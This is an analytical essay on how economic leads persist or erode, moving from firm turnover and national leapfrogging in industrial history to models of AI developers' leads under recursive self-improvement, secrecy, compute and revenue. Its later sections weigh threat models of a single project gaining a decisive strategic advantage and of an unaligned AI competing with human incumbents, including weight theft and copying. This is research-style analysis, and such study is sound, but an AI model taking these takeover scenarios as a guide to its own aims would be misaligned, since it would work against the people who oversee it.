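Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, measured the chance that one of the four largest firms in an American industry would drop out of the top four within four years. This chance rose for several decades after 1970 and fell sharply after 2000. Bessen, quoted by the business news service Enterprise, said it went from over 20% to around 10%. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of leaders would drop out in about 12 years at 20%, and in about 26 years at 10%.

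In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), a summary of the research, Bessen and his co-authors attribute most of the decline in displacement to software that large firms write for their own use. Walmart and Amazon, for example, use theirs to manage stock and speed up deliveries. The gap in spending on such software between the top firms and the next tier grew rapidly, while the gaps in mergers, research and lobbying did not change when displacement did. The decline varies by industry, and Bessen (2023) reports a smaller one for banks, from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s.

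Business dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, has declined in America since the 1980s. In Akcigit and Ates's (2020) model, the main cause is that followers learn less from leaders. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, this accounts for at least half of the decline. In the earlier example of spillovers, a tenfold lead fell to 2.6 to one in 20 years when each side gained from 30% of its rival's resources. With 10%, the lead would still be about five to one after 20 years.

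Bennett, of Duke University's business school, reported in 2020 that the largest firms had become steadily more likely to keep their places since the 1970s. But the link between one year's profits and the next year's was strongest in the mid-1980s, weakened until about 2000 and then recovered. Turnover among the weakest performers had become more volatile. He found that the growing importance of intangible capital, such as intellectual property, did not fit the pattern well, which is some evidence against Bessen's explanation. He thought changes in technology, or a better match between talented managers and firms, were more promising explanations.

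Other studies find less change or the opposite trend. Van Esbroeck's *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* finds that turnover among the top American firms has increased since 1950. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, which covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, finds that leaders' positions remained about as open to challenge as before, with some signs of decline. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* finds that the mix of concentrated and unconcentrated American industries has been fairly stable for 20 years. In *Still Insignificant* (2025), another think tank, ITIF, also plays down the growth of concentration. But concentration measures the top four firms' market share at one time, so it can stay the same whether those firms keep their places or new ones replace them.

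A fall in displacement can also have more than one cause, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) notes that slower population growth reduces the number of new firms. Leaders would then last longer because they faced fewer challengers, without becoming any stronger. In Sutton's benchmark, they would also last longer if market shares became less volatile or the initial gaps were wider.

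*Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) finds that most of the top American manufacturers in the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s came from the generation founded around 1900, although there was substantial turnover among them. SUFE's summary of the research, *A Special Generation of US Companies Remains on Top*, reports a similar pattern in Germany. In Britain, however, a new set of young firms had replaced the leaders of 1919 by 1948, and another had taken over by 2018.

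Ma and colleagues reproduce the American pattern in a model where an industrial revolution brings a technology suited to large firms, and early adopters keep learning from experience. In the model, ordinary good and bad luck for individual firms is enough to produce the turnover. They find no such lasting generation of firms in American retailing and wholesaling, where this kind of learning appears to be absent.

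## How nations keep and lose an economic lead

A country that loses its economic lead usually keeps growing, whereas a firm that loses its market can go bankrupt. Britain was the first country to industrialise. In 1860 it had about 2% of the world's people and, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimate, made a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. By 1913 Germany made slightly more than Britain, and the United States made more than twice as much as Britain.

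### How other countries overtook Britain

Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

British factory output rose by about three quarters between 1880 and 1913, but other countries' output rose faster. Population growth explains part of the difference. Between 1870 and 1913, the United States grew from 40 million people to 97 million, while Britain grew from 31 million to 46 million. Germany passed Britain in total manufacturing output, but its output per head in 1913 was still about a quarter lower.

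GDP per head gives a cleaner comparison. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) reprints Angus Maddison's estimates in 1970 US dollars.

| Country | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 288 | 454 | 972 | 2,094 | 3,981 |
| United States | | 372 | 764 | 3,211 | 6,055 |
| Netherlands | 440 | 400 | 831 | 1,773 | 4,396 |
| Japan | | 251 | 251 | 585 | 4,419 |

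Britain had itself overtaken the Netherlands, which was about 50% richer per head in 1700. From 1870 to 1950, GDP per head grew by about 1% a year in Britain and 1.8% in the United States. By the catch-up formula, Britain's 27% lead in 1870 would last 29 years at those rates, so the United States would overtake it in about 1899. Other estimates give a date within a few years of that.

One explanation historians offer for America's industrial lead is the size of its home market. Railways joined tens of millions of customers with no tariffs between them, so American firms could build huge plants and run them at full capacity. In 1913 the United States made about 32 million tons of steel, Germany 18 million and Britain 8 million.

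Another explanation is that British firms were slow to enter new industries. The English chemist William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. In the late 1870s two British cousins found a way to make good steel from phosphorus-rich ores, but Germany gained most from it because it had far more of that ore.

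In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen proposed a third explanation, that Britain was held back by its early start because it had so much money tied up in old equipment. Suppose a new mill can make a unit of cloth for 10, of which 3 pays for the building and machines, while an old mill that is already paid for can make it for 9. The owner of the old mill sensibly keeps it, and he can undersell anyone who builds a new one. Old capital can therefore explain why Britain modernised slowly, but not, by itself, why it fell behind.

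Veblen's argument works better when pieces of equipment depend on each other. His example was Britain's small railway wagons. Larger ones would have cost less to run, but the sidings, loading gear and docks fitted the small ones and often belonged to other firms. But the economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck argued in 1997 that small wagons were efficient for delivering modest loads of coal over short distances.

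The United States overtook Britain in output per worker mostly because Americans left farms for better-paid work and because services improved. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry calculated that an American factory worker already produced about 1.8 times as much as a British one around 1870, and about twice as much around 1910. Over the same period, output per American worker in the whole economy rose from about 90% of the British level to about 118%. British failures in steel and dyes can help explain lost export markets, but they account for little of the change in average income.

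### Why a leader may refuse the next technology

Brezis and colleagues asked whether success itself could cause a country to fall behind. In their model, two countries with equal numbers of workers make food and manufactured goods. A worker produces one unit of food in either country. Output per worker in manufacturing depends on how much the country has already made with the same technique. This experience spreads among local firms as workers and ideas move, but it stays inside the country.

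Suppose people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactures and 40% on food. Britain has long experience and makes 6 manufactured units per worker, while America has none and would make only 2. Britain therefore makes all the manufactures and America all the food. British workers receive 60% of world income and American workers 40%, so British wages are 1.5 times as high. More experience widens Britain's lead in productivity, but the wage ratio stays at 1.5 because manufactures become cheaper, which benefits buyers in both countries.

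A new technique then appears that yields 5 units per worker for a beginner and much more with practice. If an American wage is 1, these are the costs of making one unit:

| | Old technique | New technique |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (wage 1.5) | 1.5/6 = 0.25 | 1.5/5 = 0.30 |
| America (wage 1) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

British firms lose money if they switch to the new technique, but American firms can adopt it and undercut them. British wages must then fall to 1.2 times the American level for British factories to stay competitive, and about 12% of American workers move into manufacturing. These workers gain experience quickly, while Britain has little left to learn about the old technique.

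| American output per worker | British wage ÷ American wage | Who makes manufactures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | all British workers, 12% of Americans |
| 7.5 | 0.80 | all American workers, 10% of Britons |
| 9 | 0.67 | America only |

When American output per worker passes 6, Britain becomes the low-wage country and so the likely home of the next new technique. With these numbers, a British wage buys about 15% less at the end of the process than at the start, and an American wage buys nearly twice as much.

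British firms would not switch early even if they knew that the new technique would win, because a firm that did so would bear the higher costs while its rivals gained from the experience it created. Each firm therefore waits, and the country as a whole loses. The monopolist in Arrow's example, by contrast, delays because a new product would replace his own profits. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might raise national income by subsidising the new technique.

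Leapfrogging occurs only under four conditions. The wage gap must be large. If British wages were only 1.1 times the American level, producing with the old technique in Britain would cost 0.18 a unit, and American firms would stay out. Experience with the old technique must be of little use with the new one, and the new one must eventually be much better. At first, though, the new technique must be somewhat less productive than the old one is for experienced producers. With the original wage gap, the British would immediately adopt a technique that gave beginners more than 6 units, and nobody would adopt one that gave them fewer than 4.

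The Dutch case fits fairly well. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that wages were said to be higher in Holland than in England. The Dutch were strong in shipping, banking and trade and took little interest in cotton spinning, while the poorer English built an industry on it. Dutch GDP per head also fell between 1700 and 1820, although the Napoleonic wars were partly responsible.

The United States fits the model poorly, because the model requires the follower to have lower wages. American workers earned more than British ones for most of the nineteenth century, since land was plentiful and labour scarce. The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that high wages encouraged American manufacturers to adopt labour-saving machines, which is almost the reverse of the model's mechanism. Germany fits better because its wages were lower than Britain's.

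The assumption that experience stays within a country is also doubtful. British workers carried cotton spinning abroad despite the export bans, and Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. In 1993 Brezis and colleagues suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, and its GDP per head, adjusted for price differences, has stayed well below America's.

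### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation for both the American rise and the Japanese disappointment in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that leadership goes to the country that best spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or machine tools, which improve work in many industries. Many scholars had argued that it goes to the country that dominates the newest fast-growing industries. General-purpose technologies take decades to have their full effect, so using one widely matters more than inventing it first.

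Suppose one country invents a machine and uses it in 10% of its economy, where it raises output by 50%. Another country makes a poorer copy that raises output by only 30%, but uses it in 60% of its economy. The inventor's total output rises by 5% and the copier's by 18%.

Ding's main case is the decades before 1914. Germany led in chemicals, the most science-based industry of the time, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. He attributes this to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and agreed on common standards, such as those for screw threads. Britain knew about American methods, and in the 1850s its government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield, but that was not enough to spread the methods through British industry. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics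 and memory chips, but the United States spread computing through more of its economy and stayed ahead.

Broadberry's figures give Ding some support, because they show that American factories had a productivity lead long before electricity or synthetic chemicals could have caused it. But this lead grew little after 1870, so machine tools explain the factory lead better than the timing of the overtaking. Ding also has only a handful of changes in leadership to study, and countries that spread a technology well often differ in other ways. American engineers, for instance, also designed for a larger market and costlier labour.

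### Leads that last for centuries

National leads in the modern period have lasted one to two centuries at most. Some economists have looked for much longer ones. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, 0 AD and 1500 AD in the territory of more than 100 present-day countries. For 1500, they checked for 24 items, such as paper, steel, firearms and ocean-going ships, and recorded the type of farming. They used the most advanced culture in each territory before European colonisation, so Aztec techniques count as Mexico's. They then combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

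The index of technology in 1500 accounts for 18% of the variation in income per head between countries in 2002. Comin and colleagues also calculated a version based on ancestry, which averages the technology of the places where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. That version accounts for 50% of the variation. Western Europe scores 0.92 and sub-Saharan Africa 0.30, a gap associated with a 7.6-fold difference in income today. The actual difference is 13.3-fold.

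They suggest that existing technology makes new technology cheaper to adopt, as metalworking did for the printing press. Using the same growth rule as before, they conclude that the exponent is probably about 1, which means a proportional lead neither grows nor shrinks. They warn that some other lasting difference between countries could have produced the pattern.

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) suggests that an economic lead can reverse. It measures how prosperous former European colonies were in 1500 by the share of their people who lived in towns. The more urban half of the colonies are now, on average, about half as rich as the rest. The lands of the Mughals, Aztecs and Incas fell behind those that became the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The order reversed in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as industry spread.

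Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the institutions Europeans set up. In rich, crowded regions, colonisers could profit by taking over existing tax systems or forcing people to work in mines. Thinly populated regions offered less to extract, so Europeans settled there in large numbers and created property rights that protected most settlers. Those rights became more valuable when industry gave many people a reason to invest.

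Both results can hold because Acemoglu and colleagues track places, while Comin and colleagues track the ancestry of the people who live there now. Suppose a now-rich territory scored 0.1 in 1500, and 80% of its present population descends from people whose homelands scored 0.9. Its ancestral score is 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The territory has risen, but most of its people descend from populations that were already ahead. The original inhabitants did not share in this rise, and as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, many of them did not survive colonisation. The two studies also cover different countries, since Comin and colleagues include Europe and the parts of Asia that Europeans never colonised.

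The two studies' agreement on the ancestral pattern doesn't show which of the things settlers brought caused it. They brought tools and skills, but also laws, capital and trading links with Europe, and either study's explanation would produce the same pattern.

### How much the long-run evidence can bear

*Reversal of Fortune* relies on two indirect measures of income, figures on towns and population density. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) replaces the figures on towns with data covering more places, and finds a weak positive relationship between past and present income where the original study found a negative one. It also criticises the population density measure for not counting people per unit of farmland.

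A more general problem is that neighbouring countries resemble each other. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, compares this to laying one hilly landscape over another. If each has a few broad hills and valleys, the high ground in one will often line up by chance with high or low ground in the other. A researcher who measures both at 200 points may count 200 separate pieces of evidence when there are really only a few.

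Kelly measured how often a standard test finds a relationship where none exists by generating pairs of unrelated patterns on a square and comparing them at 200 random points. The rate should be about 5%, but it was nearly 50% when places within about a third of the square's width of each other tended to be alike. Kelly then examined 27 studies linking present conditions to the distant past and found that only about a quarter held up well.

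In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) re-tested one leading result from each of 30 such studies. The table gives the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong by chance if none existed.

| Study | Original method | Allowing for world region and latitude | Allowing for broader geographic patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and colleagues | 0.2% | 83% | 23% |
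| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.2% | 19% | 80% |

In the last of these tests, only two of the 30 studies passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove any of the studies, because the data may be too coarse to detect a real effect. Controlling for region also removes much of the variation that matters most, such as the gap between western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. The results also depend on the method. In Kelly's earlier test, random patterns explained present incomes better than the data in *Reversal of Fortune* only about 3% of the time.

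The rankings among the most advanced regions are easier to check, because they require no estimate of cause. Comin and colleagues give these average scores:

| Region | 1000 BC | 0 AD | 1500 AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Indian subcontinent | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Western Europe went from last of the four regions to first, and the Middle East from first to joint last. The scores are crude because they record whether anyone used a technology, not how many people did. But *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply to Comin and colleagues, compares eight to eleven world regions over as much as ten thousand years and also finds that their ranking stays stable only for limited periods. Comin and colleagues regard the differences among the four regions as small compared with their shared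 lead over most of the rest of the world in 1500. In the Americas, that lead helped Europeans take over the land.

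## Which parts of an AI developer's lead compound and which leak away

An AI developer that is ahead of its rivals usually has better algorithms, more computing power or more money. Better algorithms may help it find still better ones, much as Comin and colleagues suggest that metalworking made the printing press easier to adopt. Rivals can learn those algorithms too, however. They cannot copy the developer's chips and have to buy their own, but the advantage of buying early fades as faster chips come out.

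### When AI does the research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of innovation to AI:

dA/dt = A<sup>1 − β</sup>·L<sup>λ</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency, and doubling it halves the computation needed to train a model of the same ability. L is research effort. λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find.

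If people do all the research, L does not depend on A. The equation is then the growth rule with an exponent of 1 − β, so a proportional lead shrinks as long as improvements keep getting harder. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount it does rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = A<sup>1 − β + λ</sup>

The returns exponent is now 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 when the ratio λ/β is above 1. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, a lead widens slowly. Suppose β is 0.5 and a leader's algorithms are twice as efficient as a follower's. By the time the follower's algorithms have improved tenfold, the lead has grown to 2.4 to 1 if λ is 0.6, stayed at 2 to 1 if λ is 0.5, or shrunk to 1.7 to 1 if λ is 0.4.

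If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, λ/β equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have each grown roughly that fast, but estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table shows the ratio each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

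| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages, but even the two that cover all stages are far apart. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless efficiency growth speeds up as much, the true ratio is lower than the table suggests.

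AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strongly better models speed it up. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Based on past models, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. If λ/β is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

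They compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. With λ and β both at 1, this implies a returns exponent of about 0.6, so a proportional lead in algorithms would shrink.

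The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if a twofold gain came entirely from the last eight points, it would be only 9% a point.

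The authors conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Developers' own figures show that they use AI much more than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its staff went from copying chatbots' answers into their text editors to letting AI agents write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about that report, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic launched its coding tool, and each person produces eight times as much code. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

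An eightfold rise in code does not mean that research moves eight times as fast. The company's engineers claimed only half that gain in productivity, and researchers also have to choose questions and wait for experiments to finish.

### Whether computing power limits the feedback

Researchers disagree about how much AI can speed up research without more chips. Developers test new algorithms by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on the final training of models it released, and most of the rest went to experiments.

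Suppose a developer gets ten times as much AI labour L but has the same computing power E for experiments. If research effort equals √(L·E), it rises 3.2-fold. If labour and chips are poor substitutes, and effort equals 2/(1/L + 1/E), it rises only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour would at most double it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by studying how developers responded to changes in the prices of labour and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

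Algorithms may also need large training runs to be useful. The usual assumption is that ability C equals A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which C is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Suppose two developers both have an A of 10, but one trains with 4 units of computing power and the other with 2. The first has twice the ability of the second under the usual assumption (40 against 20), and four times as much under the alternative (16 against 4). Under the alternative, the second developer would gain nothing from stealing better algorithms until it could afford to train with more than 10 units.

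A lead gained from AI research may also stop growing. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts the cost of that step to zero, the total cost only halves, and the leader must then improve the other step by slower means. Rivals making the same discoveries a few months later can then catch up.

### Secret ideas

Ideas leak when staff change jobs, when spies steal them, or when people can tell from a product how it works. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could still pull far ahead. In his model, each AI project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides which to publish. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the most secrets has the most ideas to use, even if the others together discover many more.

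His model leaves out how long a secret lasts, but this is easy to add. Suppose the leader finds 10 secret ideas a year and its rival finds 8, and the two never find the same one. If nothing leaks, the lead grows by two ideas a year. If every secret becomes public D years after it is found, the leader eventually holds 10D secrets and the rival 8D, so the lead stops growing at 2D ideas.

The lead can also be measured by how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level of knowledge. Together, the two projects add 18 ideas a year to what everybody knows, so the rival needs 2D/18 years. If other people publish another 82 ideas a year, the rival needs only 2D/100 years.

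| Years until a secret leaks | Lead in ideas | Lead in time, two projects alone | Lead in time, with 82 other ideas a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 weeks | 4 days |
| 1 | 2 | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 | 6 | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead was enough for world conquest, and reasoned that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial era did. He thought a project could get such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, and because investors would fund the project for years before it had to sell anything. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

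*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021; "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) withdrew one of the main steps in the original post's argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A note on the original post now says that the promised improved version was never written because the argument "made a big mistake".

He explains the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. Both accelerate, so the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Under the growth rule, a follower with the same r as the leader likewise takes the same path later, whatever the exponent a, so the lead in time stays constant and only its size in resources changes.

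When AI progress speeds up, a developer's lead in time shrinks if most of the progress comes from outside its project. Suppose the leader is three years ahead and the whole field finds 100 ideas a year, so the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the field becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to gain 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks. If it finds only a tenth of the field's ideas, or 100 a year, it would take 27 years to find the other 2,700, even if its rival had no secret ideas of its own.

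In his review, Kokotajlo still held that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. If progress sped up tenfold, a four-month lead would then be worth about as much as a three-year lead was before. He also still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years.

One reader suggested that leaks depend on people and social habits, which would not speed up as much as research. If both projects in the example find ideas ten times as fast but a secret still lasts a year, the leader is 20 ideas ahead instead of two. Its lead is still six weeks, but six weeks now contain as much progress as 14 months did before. If secrets last only a tenth as long, the lead goes back to two ideas, or four days. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader but was not sure they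 would help enough.

Sharing can also speed up the whole field while it erodes the lead. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models developers whose advances help both themselves and each other. Suppose each unit of progress leads to 0.7 units more at the same developer in the next development cycle, and 0.4 units at its rival. Neither developer could keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two together can, because each unit leads to 1.1 units in total. If only one of them makes an initial advance of 1 unit, they gain 0.7 and 0.4 units in the next cycle, and 0.65 and 0.56 in the one after. Their combined progress per cycle grows from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21 units, while the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09.

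If each developer instead kept everything secret and turned each unit of its own into 1.1 units, the difference would grow by 10% every cycle. In Burtsev's scenario of closed laboratories, which uses illustrative numbers, the gap between developers gradually widens.

### How long the best model stays best

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

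The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because a developer often replaces its own best model. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, with a score of 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, it was the first Anthropic model to lead since 2024, according to the news site ProPakistani. A one-point margin is small for a score that combines many tests, so some changes at the top may be measurement error.

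Release timing alone can change which developer has the best model. Suppose two developers progress at the same speed, with one always a month ahead in research. The leader releases a model every four months, and its rival releases one two months after each of the leader's. Each new model is then the best available, so first place changes every two months even though the research lead stays the same. If the leader were three months ahead, the rival's models would never take first place. The frequent changes in practice therefore suggest that the leading developers are usually no more than a few months apart.

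Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long weaker competitors take to catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, a difference too small to show that the gap is widening. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of questions about photos of furniture assembly.

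The four-month lag in ability between open and closed models does not show how long secrets last, because makers of open models can discover the same ideas themselves or train their models on the answers of closed ones. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Even so, four months is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to copy the atomic bomb.

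These comparisons include only models that developers have released. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in early July and about $600 a day in late August. His best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using it for about a month before customers could. This delay benefits a developer if its best model speeds up its research, but its lead in released models does not include that benefit.

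### Chips and revenue

A lead in computing power does not leak away, but maintaining it takes constant spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. Companies' share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80%. The data cover only a small part of the world's AI chips, so these shares are approximate.

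The world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A developer's share of it would fall from 40% to 26% after one year and 22% after two if the developer bought only 20% of the new chips. Its share soon depends almost entirely on what it can buy each year, as with the navies whose old battleships lost their value.

A better model can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train a better model. Revenue at leading developers has grown roughly threefold a year, about as fast as total computing power, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. A developer can therefore lose its lead if investors come to expect more from a rival, even while its own sales are growing.

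Customers can also switch developers quickly. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $5.5 billion and Anthropic had about $1 billion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by August 2026. To keep its 5.5-to-1 lead, OpenAI would have needed more than $350 billion a year, far more than it was earning. The companies calculate these figures differently, but not differently enough to explain a change this large. The paper adds that open models can now do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth, which suggests that Anthropic's position is not secure either.

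### Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest

A country could keep an AI lead more easily than a company if its whole economy grew faster as it got larger. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a case where AI could do almost all work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output. The essay models this with the growth rule at an exponent of 2, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

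With an exponent of 2, an economy that starts with 60% of world output would have 86% by the time it had grown tenfold, because the rest of the world would have grown only 2.5 times. Countries that trade with each other count as one economy here, so a country with 25% could not outgrow a bloc containing everyone else. Forethought therefore argues that the leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. A comparable rise relative to everyone else would take the United States from 25% to roughly 70%.

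The leader would also have to do without some trade. No country has the whole chip supply chain, for instance, so a sudden break in trade would cut output sharply. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy doubled every year or faster, because it would recover quickly.

Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. Other countries can take finished products apart and train models on the answers of any AI that the leader sells. American AI companies would also earn more by selling their services abroad than by keeping them at home. In the essay's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. The factories and robots would then be in Germany, where the robots could build more. To prevent this, a government would have to stop many profitable sales, which Forethought thinks would take a large, well-coordinated effort. It thinks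 the most likely case is a group of allies extending existing controls on chip exports.

A single company could coordinate its sales more easily, but it would start with a much smaller share of the world's factories and machines. Forethought supposes that a company gets a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion worth of robots and other equipment. If this equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion when the monopoly ended, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world has. If it doubled once a year, which is the essay's estimate for the period soon after AI matches human abilities, it would be worth only $1.7 trillion.

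## Where history stops being a guide to self-improving AI

A company whose robots doubled every month would still be run by people and compete with other people. An unaligned AI would be a different kind of challenger from any in history. Some of the differences would help it, and others would help the incumbents.

### Ability and the pace of research

Past armies differed in training and weapons, but all consisted of humans, who could usually work out in time what the enemy was doing. Under Lanchester's linear law, a side with 1% of all the soldiers in a battle needs soldiers 99 times as effective as its opponent's to draw. Under the square law, they must be 9,801 times (99 squared) as effective. No large human army has sustained an advantage of that size. An AI much more capable than people might sustain one, and a 99-to-1 lead in resources would then be a much smaller advantage than in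 any past war. The same difference in capability would help the incumbents if they had the more capable AI.

The closest precedent for rivals of very different ability is the competition between humans and other large animals. Humans were once a small population among many such animals, and humans and their livestock now make up more than nine tenths of all mammals by weight. The incumbents fared much worse here than in the record of wars, but the other animals could not foresee the competition or build anything in response.

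Past leaders also did not become cleverer by being ahead. Britain's early factories paid for more engineers, but each engineer was about as able as before. If AI does the research, a better model may also be a better researcher, and the returns exponent could rise above 1. That would favour whoever was ahead at the time, whether a careful developer, a careless one or an AI that nobody controlled. So far, measured leads between developers have lasted only months.

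In a comment on Forethought's essay about one country outgrowing the rest, Kokotajlo applied his point about slow leaks to countries. If China's progress became 100 times as fast as normal and its ideas took a year to reach the United States, he argued, China would make a century of ordinary progress in that time. Another participant replied that the acceleration might not last, in which case other countries would get equally good AI and might still have years to build their own robots and factories.

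### Copying, hiding and destruction

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread quickly and cheaply once their weights are public. It treats this speed as the main difference between the two technologies. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain the model's skills. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb, whereas a thief with a model's weights and suitable chips could use the model the same day.

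Theft removes a leader's advantage in quality but not in quantity. Suppose a developer has a million chips, a thief has 10,000, and each chip runs one copy of the model. After the theft both have the same AI, but the developer runs 100 times as many copies. This is close to the contest Christiano describes, so incumbents who lost their secrets might still keep their share. Fast copying also helps the developer. Japan could not train pilots quickly enough after Midway, whereas a developer that has trained one model can make as many copies as its chips can run.

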